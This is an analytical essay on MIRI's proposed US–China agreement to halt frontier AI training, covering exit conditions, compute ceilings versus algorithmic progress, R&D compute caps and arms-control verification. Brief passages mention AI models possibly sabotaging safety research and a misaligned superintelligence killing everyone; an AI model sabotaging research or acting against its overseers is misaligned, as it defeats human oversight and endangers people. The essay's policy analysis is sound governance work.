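MIRI had revised its proposal before most of these objections appeared. The treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It* website relied on a strong central agency modeled on the one that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the November 2025 paper, MIRI moved much of that agency's power to the United States and China.

| | Treaty draft for the book | November 2025 agreement |
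|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 countries: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones | The United States and China at first, with room for others |
| Decisions | Usually by majority vote | By consensus, with a veto for each member |
| Verification | Mainly by the central agency | Mainly by the United States and China, using their own intelligence services |
| Training methods | No list of approved methods | A whitelist for monitored training runs, updated over time |
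| Safety research | Countries may make voluntary contributions to fund it | No such provision in the article on funding |

The new arrangement reflects the balance of power more realistically. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to let a majority of other countries decide how it could use its own data centers, and each would want to check the other's compliance itself. The technical body would have to give them everything it learned, unfiltered.

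The whitelist helps developers because they would know which methods they could use in a large training run. It helps scientists with new ideas less, since a new method would not be on the list. Dropping the line about safety funding looks like a mistake, given how much of the criticism concerned the effect on alignment research, and the line would be easy to restore.

The drafters also added a plan for reaching the agreement in stages and stopped calling it a treaty. One of them said renaming it was mostly rhetorical and joked that the next version might be called a deal.

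### How a halt would end

Supporters of Plan A complained that MIRI had no exit plan. A defender of the MIRI agreement replied that Plan A barely had one either. The agreement creates a body that can change the rules, which could allow development to resume once there was a convincing safety case (a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough). The defender thought it would be pointless to specify the details now, since people would know more by then.

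A critic answered that if the body began to approve AI development, the world would be back in Plan A. The defender largely agreed, seeing the two plans as different routes to the same outcome. MIRI has said publicly that it does not want to ban superintelligence forever. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that it would be great to build a superintelligence one day if people could properly steer it.

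The agreement's text partly supports the defender. The council would hold a review conference every three years and could amend any article. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions. They mention progress on alignment and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring, and they expect that leaders may want to deal with mass unemployment and concentration of power first. But these conditions appear in their discussion, not in the fifteen articles, so governments would not agree to them by signing.

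The voting rule is another difficulty. Because the council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the halt in place indefinitely. Scher and colleagues consider this a strength, since it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But a government that was behind in AI when the halt began might refuse to lift it just to hold back its rival, however good the safety case for lifting it. Under the book's treaty draft, a majority could overrule that government.

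The agreement has an exit, so the critics were wrong if they meant that it had none, but they were right that nobody has said what evidence would be enough to use it. Plan A has the same gap, because nobody can yet apply "very high confidence" in alignment as a test.

One critic thought the paper blurred the difference between claiming that the world needs to stop for decades and claiming that it might need to. The critic accepted only the second claim. The announcement by Scher and colleagues says that a halt "could mean decades," and their paper explains that the agreement would permit a long halt even if leaders later decided a short one was enough. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. These statements answer the criticism, although a long halt is the default because the agreement has no end date.

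Some critics also worried that a long halt would end in a sudden burst of progress. The defender replied that a world able to stop AI could also restart it slowly, but this is true only if governments end the halt on purpose, not if it collapses.

The defender also made the political argument that no government would adopt either plan all at once, and that countries that had fully carried out Plan A would be only two or three steps from a halt. This is convincing for the early steps, since both plans begin with finding the chips, inspecting data centers and building trust between the two governments. It is less convincing for the later ones, because companies under Plan A would still be training large models and selling better products every year, and would have a lot to lose from a halt. A halt is also simpler in some ways, because inspectors only have to check that nobody is training a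 large new model. At least one supporter of Plan A did not rest the case on politics and thought a halt might even be more popular with people who dislike technology, since Plan A would automate much of the economy.

### Carlsmith on stopping and restarting

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives a more systematic account of the problem. It discusses capability restraint, the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic, one of the companies such an agreement would restrict, but writes in a personal capacity.

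He argues that making each new generation of AI safe takes time, even if AI does most of the work. If people admit that in some realistic situations humanity survives only by slowing down, but refuse to prepare for slowing down, then in his view their plan for those situations is to die. He therefore sees a strong case for "building the brakes," which would give governments the option of stopping if the evidence got worse. Someone could accept this without wanting a halt today. MIRI's *AI governance to avoid extinction*, an earlier research agenda, also proposes first building the means to stop, which it calls an Off Switch, and halting at some later point.

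Carlsmith is less sure that restraint would work well between countries. He distinguishes red-lighting, or stopping further progress, from green-lighting, or approving new development once it is safe enough. Red-lighting is easier to design, because international inspectors would have to understand a new system before approving it, and that could mean sharing a company's algorithms and other secrets with rival countries.

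Under the MIRI agreement, the American and Chinese inspectors at a monitored training run could not take data or storage devices out of the building, but they would remember the code they had read. This may not matter much for small models, but it would matter a great deal if the council were ever asked to approve a superintelligence.

MIRI's defenders propose, roughly, that governments stop first and work out the rest later. Carlsmith thinks this is possible, but warns that unless the halt stays fully effective for a long time, questions about restarting could soon become urgent. His main reason is that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power that the agreement fails to control can produce more capable AI. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent this, so the case for deciding later how to end the halt depends heavily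 on those restrictions, which are the part of the agreement that its drafters have defined least well.

Carlsmith also warns that restraint can do harm. International control might concentrate power in a few hands, especially if it included a joint process for approving new AI, and badly designed limits might give authoritarian governments an advantage. A clumsy attempt could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might also build up during a slowdown and then reach society before it had time to adapt. These dangers apply to both Plan A and a halt, but the risk of concentrated power may be greater under Plan A because it has to keep approving new systems.

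### The AI Futures Project in December 2026

By the end of 2026 the practical disagreement had narrowed. On December 1, Eli Lifland (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's position in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He says the United States should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as Plan A or Plan S, and he links to MIRI's paper for Plan S.

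The AI Futures Project had not adopted MIRI's view that a long halt is best. In July, one of Plan A's authors still ranked Plan S, the halt, below Plan A, though well above plans without a deal. The same author thought that if there were very little risk of the deal breaking down, the two would be close in value and the halt might even be better. Lifland's post adds that either would be an acceptable aim for negotiators, and that the pause should come before the talks.

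Lifland argues for a deal on the grounds that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI to help them. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, the project's fallback is Plan B, in which the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China and look for ways to slow China down.

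## Would a fixed compute threshold stay useful?

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP limits how much computation goes into training a model, but each year developers can train more capable models with the same amount. Unless research stopped, a model trained at the ceiling in 2030 would be more capable than one trained at it in 2025, perhaps by a wide margin. The drafters and their critics both acknowledge this. They disagree about how many years of protection the ceiling provides, and what governments should add to it or use instead.

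### Two years or two thousand

The ceiling works together with the limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware. At the 8-bit speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 chips would take about two years (6.25 × 10⁷ seconds) to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A training run of that length would be unprecedented, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* suggests that someone might notice it.

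A commenter on MIRI's announcement made a similar calculation and concluded that the hardware limit was too strict. The commenter started from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate for the largest training runs of late 2025, and assumed each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. At half capacity, 16 chips would need 1,981 years to complete such a run. Since the largest runs had caused no catastrophe, the commenter thought governments could safely allow smaller ones, and suggested a limit of about 64 H100s. These would take 50 years to match a frontier run even if algorithms became ten times as efficient.

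The two answers differ by a factor of 1,000 because the commenter's calculation uses a training run 500 times as large and chips half as fast. One of MIRI's drafters replied that the size of the run explained most of the disagreement, and preferred to use the chips' 8-bit speed because developers have begun to train at that precision.

Both sums are right. Someone with unmonitored chips would need two years to exceed MIRI's ceiling, and 1,981 years to repeat a frontier run using the methods of late 2025. The longer figure is reassuring only if methods don't improve. The commenter allowed for a tenfold improvement, but if efficiency triples every year, developers would achieve that in about two years.

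### How fast the ceiling loses value

Researchers call this improvement algorithmic progress, and several estimates put it at about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites Epoch AI, a research group that found the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. It also cites Dario Amodei, who guessed a fourfold gain per year, and a study of falling prices that estimated about threefold. At threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a late-2025 run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP about 5.7 years later, because the earlier run used 500 times as much compute and 3^5.7 is about 500.

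MIRI's own team now thinks algorithmic progress is much faster. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the lowest training compute used to reach each of several scores on a benchmark index fell among models released between 2023 and 2025. The median result was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. After weighing this against earlier research, the author settled on an estimate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

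| Efficiency gain per year | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches a 5 × 10²⁶ run | Years until one H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 4× | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 16× | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 20× | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 60× | 1.5 | 0.7 |

The higher estimate is shaky. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* pointed out that its results for individual scores ranged from about 2-fold to tens of thousands-fold. The reader also suspected that two models with unusually wasteful training, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the average. The author removed both and still got a median of 16-fold and an average of 44-fold, and the reader withdrew that part of the objection. Other problems remain. Developers may train newer models with the benchmarks in mind, and newer models often spend more computation on each answer, which makes their training look more efficient than it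 was. Even so, the reader agreed that threefold was too low, and predicted that the compute needed to reach one fairly high score would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year.

Two Chinese models illustrate the problem. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on the index with about a tenth of the training compute. The older model is well above MIRI's ceiling and the newer one is just below it, so the treaty would have forbidden the older model, but inspectors could have approved the newer one despite its higher score.

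The lower estimates mostly describe pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The higher ones also include later training and whatever developers learned from existing models. The broader measure is more relevant to a treaty, because someone trying to build a dangerous model below the ceiling would use every available method. But the 20-fold row is not a forecast for a world with a treaty, because the rate comes from an industry that was spending heavily, publishing some of its methods and releasing stronger models for others to copy.

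### More from a finished model

Inference scaling also gets around a cap on training compute, since a user can, sometimes at little cost, let an existing model work on a problem longer or run many copies at once. MIRI's analysis of algorithmic progress mentions an experiment in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and argues that a criminal will care more about whether a model can do the job than about the cost of the computation. The reader who criticized the estimates replied that cost does matter for harder and more valuable work.

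The treaty guards against some uses of inference better than others. Sixteen H100s might be plenty for a cyberattack, but running thousands of AI researchers around the clock would take a large data center, which the treaty would put under inspection. But inspectors would find it harder to work out what an existing model is doing than to check that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues accepted this limitation in 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence. They wrote that if models could do substantial AI research, governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive.

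That condition is now much closer to being met. In November 2026, Tom Davidson of Forethought reviewed a report by METR, an organization that tests AI models, and concluded in *Updates from METR report* that extra labor from AI had already roughly doubled the speed of AI research. He also thought full automation was nearer than he had believed. MIRI's agreement lets people keep using any model from before it takes effect, so each year of delay adds more capable models that lowering the ceiling would not affect.

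Developers can also improve a finished model with more training, such as reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks successfully. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering.

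MIRI's separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training is a reasonable response. It is only one five-thousandth of the compute in a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, but nobody can say with confidence how much a developer could achieve with it, and MIRI lists this uncertainty among the weaknesses of compute thresholds. As worded, the limit also applies to each post-training run. Inspectors would have to approve anything above 10²² FLOP, but the agreement should say whether a developer could do several permitted runs on the same model in succession.

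In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. A commenter on MIRI's efficiency estimates found some reassurance in this. If models trained with little compute owe their abilities to models trained with much more, someone has to train the larger model first, and a treaty would prevent that. Distillation could therefore bring small models closer to the best model that existed when the treaty began, but it would be a poor way to surpass that model. This limits the danger, though it is less reassuring if the best existing model can already do AI research.

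MIRI's definition of a training run does not mention computation spent by one model to produce training data for another. A proposal on LessWrong would close this gap by counting all the computation in a model's history, including that of any model that helped to write its data. Developers could avoid the extra accounting by using only data that provably existed before September 2021. This rule would be very strict, because it would exclude most text written since then unless someone could trace its origin.

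### Why the drafters also restrict research

If nothing slows algorithmic progress, a treaty body could keep lowering the ceiling, as MIRI's draft would allow, but the ceiling would soon be too low for anyone to enforce. Suppose the aim is to keep new models no more capable than a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP when the treaty began. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP after two years, which 16 H100s could perform in 80 days. If efficiency grew 20-fold each year, the ceiling would have to fall to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the same chips could perform in less than two days.

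The limit on unmonitored chips would have to shrink at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall below one within three years on the slower estimate and within one year on the faster. Scher and colleagues point out that consumer computers would eventually be dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor these, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research. They also worry about sudden jumps, which would give less warning than steady progress, and about different kinds of AI that might need little computing power.

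One commenter on the thresholds thought that 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence, if someone knew how to build it. A single H100 could perform that many operations in a little over a day. The commenter concluded that policy should not depend on enforcing such a limit. Nobody has shown that such an efficient method exists, but if it does, a secret discovery of it would defeat the treaty whatever ceiling governments had chosen.

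A cap on training might itself slow research into making training more efficient. MIT's FutureTech group tested past innovations and found that most brought small savings that did not vary with the size of the training run. Some, however, saved more as runs grew, and according to the group's *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, these account for most of the gains in pretraining efficiency over the last decade. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves only about 10 percent at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If most progress is like this, developers confined to 10²⁴ FLOP would gain less from new ideas than the trend suggests, and would find it harder to discover which ideas work at large scale.

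This could make a fixed ceiling last longer than the table implies, but probably not long enough to make restrictions on research unnecessary. Researchers who examined a catalogue of past innovations estimated that about half would have been possible under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. MIRI's ceiling is far higher. Developers could also test ideas by improving models built before the treaty.

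The research rules would have to cover training data as well as what people usually think of as algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using every combination of the model designs and public datasets typical of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per model, so the balance may differ at larger scales. If it doesn't, a ban on new designs would miss most of the progress. MIRI's agreement counts selecting and generating data as methods of AI development, so officials would have to distinguish forbidden work on training data from the text filtering and cleaning that search engines and libraries also do.

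If the research restrictions failed only in part, the treaty would still offer some protection. Monitored runs could use only whitelisted methods, so a researcher who made a secret discovery would have to keep any run that used it below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP or hide it. For a run of that size to match one of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, methods would have to become 50,000 times more efficient, which would take almost ten years at threefold annual progress and 3.6 years at 20-fold. A scattered group working in secret would probably advance more slowly than the whole industry does now. The ceiling could therefore stay useful despite occasional cheating, but not if most scientists ignored the research ban.

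### The case for a low number

Besides uncertainty about where danger begins, MIRI gives several reasons for setting the ceiling below the frontier. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. MIRI compares the situation to driving in fog toward a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake. It also expected any treaty to take a year or two to come into effect, by which time each FLOP would be more productive.

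They considered a higher ceiling, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a run of 10²⁴ on 1,000, and a ceiling that is too low denies people useful technology. A run at the proposed ceiling would cost only about a million dollars. But they gave more weight to the danger of setting the ceiling too high. They call their choice a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10²⁴ FLOP and the methods available before the treaty, or with 10²² FLOP and whatever people discovered illegally afterward.

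The commenter who wanted to allow 64 H100s has a fair point about the present. If models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP are safe enough to sell, a new model trained with the same methods and a five-hundredth of the compute is unlikely to end the world. But that 500-fold gap is also the treaty's safety margin against better methods. It would last almost six years if training efficiency improved threefold a year, and about two years if it improved 20-fold a year. A treaty with an initial ceiling near the frontier would have almost no margin.

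Another commenter objected that MIRI's ceiling is far below the level at which any existing law treats a model as especially powerful, so politicians might dismiss it. The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk is ten times as high. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the total. The commenter suspected that legislators had chosen their numbers for political rather than safety reasons. One of MIRI's team agreed that politics was part of the explanation, and said the treaty's drafters had concentrated on safety.

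The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because crossing the threshold in those laws only brings duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. LawAI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* discusses other legal uses of thresholds, such as indicating that a developer could have foreseen harm. If a threshold that triggers duties is too low, companies do some unnecessary paperwork, and if it is too high, regulators learn about a dangerous model too late. A misplaced threshold for a ban does more harm, because it could deny people a harmless medical model or allow what the treaty is meant to prevent.

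Politicians can also abandon thresholds quickly. President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, the first to set one, soon after he took office. Experts have not reached a consensus either. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which questioned 166 experts in late 2024, says it is still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. AI developers have objected to the whole approach. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and that a model's abilities are a poor guide to its risk. Cohere sells AI models and would have to comply with such rules, but its first claim has held up over the last few years.

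### The jump in 2026

New evidence arrived in November 2026, when OpenAI published a record of its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that the industry adopt it as a shared measure. Two days later, METR analyzed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that, on a logarithmic scale, the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

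This doesn't mean algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss falls when a developer uses more compute as well as when it uses better methods. A treaty's ceiling would stop only the progress that comes from more compute. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought more efficient use of compute was a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, the ceiling is losing its usefulness faster than when MIRI proposed it.

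*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less alarming explanation, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it benefited from two years of ordinary research at once and could also use the computing power it had built up. On this account, the jump was partly catching up, and a good deal of it came from larger runs that a treaty would have forbidden. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Broader capability indexes did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a note in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

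The evidence supports a rate faster than threefold, but it can't show whether tenfold or fiftyfold is closer. If OpenAI published each model's training compute alongside its loss, outsiders could separate the effect of efficiency from the effect of size.

Pachocki's yardstick, loss, might also replace the FLOP count. A developer that found a more efficient method would reach a limit on loss with less compute, so the limit would not go out of date in the same way. Companies can also predict loss from small experiments, which is an advantage over limiting capabilities directly. But a particular loss does not obviously correspond to particular abilities. When OpenAI's chart appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which point on it. Developers also use different data and divide text into pieces differently, which makes their losses hard to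 compare.

The larger problem is that loss does not measure anything after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which also publishes the company's own curve. According to Mowshowitz, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the change to reasoning models. A limit on loss would have missed nearly all of that progress. Lorica, drawing on Anthropic's post, notes that such a limit would also encourage developers to work more on reinforcement learning. It would also leave them time to find better training methods.

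### Capping research instead of training runs

Some reformers have concluded that governments should limit the work of improving AI, whatever form it takes. Companies do this work by running experiments, training models and, increasingly, having existing models write code and test ideas, all of which use computing power. An AI R&D compute cap would limit the total, so a company could not escape it by moving from pretraining to reinforcement learning or by using thousands of AI systems as researchers. A ceiling on single training runs has no effect on research done by AI systems.

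The AI Futures Project published the most detailed version, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), in August 2026 as a proposal for American law that could later become international. It would require AI companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their computing power on running models for outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else, including research that makes models more capable. During a temporary pause, the share for customers could be 100 percent.

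Auditors with extensive access to the companies would check how the companies used their chips. A company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety allocation, so the auditors would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety, which is often hard to tell. The company could still use that allocation to make its models more capable, but its competitors would get the results free and outsiders could see what it was doing. The government would measure the capabilities of the best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages if progress was too fast.

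The proposal includes an alternative that directly limits the use of AI models for AI research. Companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for this purpose. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps to build the next, and would give people more time to discover whether a model was sabotaging the research.

Others have made similar proposals. IFP, an American think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, then have policy encourage companies that exceed a threshold to move computing power and staff into products or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulation should focus on companies instead of models, and could apply to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing power. This spending threshold would trigger oversight,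 much as the EU's threshold does, but would not itself impose a cap.

An R&D cap handles inference scaling and post-training much better than a training ceiling does, but algorithmic progress could still weaken it. Researchers could find more efficient methods with their 5 percent, only more slowly. Because the cap is a percentage, a developer that doubles its stock of chips also doubles the computing power it may spend on research, unless the government tightens the rule. An absolute limit would avoid this, but regulators would have to choose and defend another number.

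An R&D cap would also be harder to enforce between rivals. Inspectors at most sites under MIRI's agreement would only have to establish that no large training run was taking place. To enforce an R&D cap, they would have to know what each job was for, because the same model on the same chips might be used to answer a customer's question or to design its successor. An American auditor could probably find this out at an American company, but a Chinese inspector would need access to customers' data and commercial secrets. For an international agreement, that may be a bigger obstacle than having to revise a FLOP limit regularly.

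## Arms control scholars on verification

Any limit on AI computing needs inspectors, who learn things that a rival government would like to know. Arms control scholars have studied this problem since the early Cold War, but hardly any have written about the compute treaties. The fullest attempt to apply their work is Mark Daley's *Proving the Negative*, published in August 2026 on the national security site War on the Rocks. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, draws on the history of arms control to warn that inspections reveal secrets, that better monitoring also makes for better spying, and that governments decide on political grounds how much monitoring is enough. The article does not mention any of the draft treaties.

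### A warning instead of a limit

Daley applies these ideas to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set compute threshold, and could proceed only if the other could monitor it. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and request access to a site if something looked wrong. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

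This arrangement is weaker than any of the drafts because it has no ceiling. A country could train a model of any size as long as it told the other side and let them watch. The aim is to keep either government from being surprised. Daley thinks both might want this if neither expected a short lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could be decisive, the leading country would have little reason to warn the other.

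Most of the monitoring would also work for a cap. MIRI's agreement also requires developers to report larger training runs in advance, and its inspectors would look at the same chips and the same kinds of records. An early stage of MIRI's plan, in which the two countries notify each other before major runs, is close to Daley's case. But a cap needs more certainty, because a single secret run could produce the system MIRI's agreement exists to prevent, while a country that missed one under Daley's agreement would lose some warning time.

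The weaker agreement, which requires inspection but sets no cap, may be harder for governments to accept than a cap. A Cold War study from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the Soviet view that inspection without disarmament was tantamount to espionage. A government could say the same of a system that opens its data centers to a rival without limiting what the rival does, whereas a cap at least offers restraint in return.

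It might also give the leading country a reason to join. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher argued that AI differs from nuclear weapons because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its owner along with everyone else. A government that believed this would not want to win the race, but one that didn't would still hope to keep its lead, as Daley describes.

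### What inspectors would learn

The warning about secrets comes from Coe and Vaynman (2019), who ask in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* why states seldom agree to limits that would save both sides a great deal of money. They argue that monitoring has to be thorough enough to catch a cheat without revealing so much that it helps the other side in a war, and that sometimes no amount of monitoring meets both conditions. Fear of cheating alone does not explain why agreements are rare, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors in.

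They set this out in a model where one state might arm in secret while another watches. In each period, a secret effort costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, the other state notices it with probability τ. Without inspectors, an agreement can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is what the agreement is worth to the two states together, compared with having none. *G* is what a state gains by cheating and getting the weapon, and δ slightly discounts the future. The left side is the reward a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

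If λ is 10 percent and we leave out the cost and the discount, the agreement has to be worth as much as the weapon to deter cheating when nobody can notice a failed effort. If the other state notices half of failed efforts, it has to be worth only 18 percent as much. But if the weapon is worth more than ten times the agreement, even certain detection of failed efforts will not deter cheating. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show why governments' expectations of superintelligence matter so much. If governments expect it to give them lasting dominance, better detectors may not be enough to deter them from cheating.

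Inspections make violations easier to detect, but they can also expose other secrets. Coe and Vaynman give the example of Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The inspectors needed to see Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security, but the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Similarly, a government might keep inspectors out of a data center to protect its intelligence work, and its rival couldn't tell whether it was hiding a training run.

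Two of their other cases are more encouraging. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors, because battleships took years to build and spies could count them in the shipyards. The very largest data centers are somewhat similar. The other case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. Later talks produced narrower inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

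Coe and Vaynman credit the new procedures with making the treaty possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power between the two rounds must also account for some of the change. Still, the sensor is a good model for AI verification because it shows whether a party is complying with the treaty and reveals very little else.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why such a device is easier to design for some technologies than for others. They compared 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, asking whether an outsider can tell the military version of each from the civilian one, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it for other purposes. When a technology is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one thing will see many others.

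| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Few other uses** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to agreement | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many other uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and space systems: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that governments regulate how states use such technologies instead of whether they possess them.

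This conclusion concerns military uses of AI and applies only partly to a compute cap. The 2023 treaty draft and the MIRI agreement would ban large training runs whoever carried them out, so inspectors would have to tell a large training run from other work, which is easier than deciding whether a model is military. But an inspector could still learn far more at a data center than at a nuclear power plant, because one data center may serve shoppers, banks, spies and weapons designers. That makes a cap more like limits on warships and aircraft, which states did agree to, but with tightly restricted inspections or none. It also weakens the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors see little of a country's wider military strength.

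Regulating behavior would not serve the drafters' purpose. As Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, it lets states respond only once the damage is done.

### Better monitoring, better spying

Daley accepts that new technology can let states check more while intruding less, but points out that the analysis that finds a forbidden training run can also find secrets in harmless records. Routine reports could together reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and a record of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival could combine these with satellite images and hiring data. It could also keep everything and examine it again years later with better AI, so a government deciding what to hand over has to guess what future systems could infer from it.

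Daley's remedy is a design requirement called filterability. The equipment would separate the finding on treaty compliance from all other information, and the inspected country could check what the inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state, and that it could not limit what spies learn elsewhere.

The MIRI agreement would give both governments everything its technical body learned. Each would be reassured by what it learned about the other but alarmed by how much the other learned about it. Scher and colleagues concede that some information would leak. They could probably reduce the leaks by letting each government examine the instruments and test them freely, while limiting what the instruments report.

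### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering the United States three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, where they might also spy. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, but the gap between three and seven came to symbolize the whole dispute.

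Each government had based its number on how much doubt it could accept, and no seismologist had calculated either one. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty that the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have required inspectors.

Daley's last warning is that some officials will exploit honest uncertainty about verification in AI, as they did with nuclear testing. It draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist who wrote her doctoral thesis on *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990). Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions, but officials still choose among them. Opponents of the test ban pointed to a real way of muffling an underground explosion and assumed the conditions most favorable to a cheating country, while supporters stressed how hard it would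 be to do. According to an older abstract, *Politics of verification*, both sides exaggerated, and the public could not judge between them because nearly all the evidence was secret.

American officials tried to define a standard for effective verification. According to New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, the negotiator Paul Nitze said it meant detecting any militarily significant violation in time to deny the other side its benefit. Secretary of State James Baker later added patterns of small violations. This test is sensible for a compute cap, but demanding. At the speed MIRI assumes, 1,000 unmonitored H100s would reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, so inspectors would have to find them within that time. Daley likewise argues that detection comes too late once someone has trained and copied a model. Officials would still have to argue about which violations are significant,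 and the answer would keep changing as algorithms improved.

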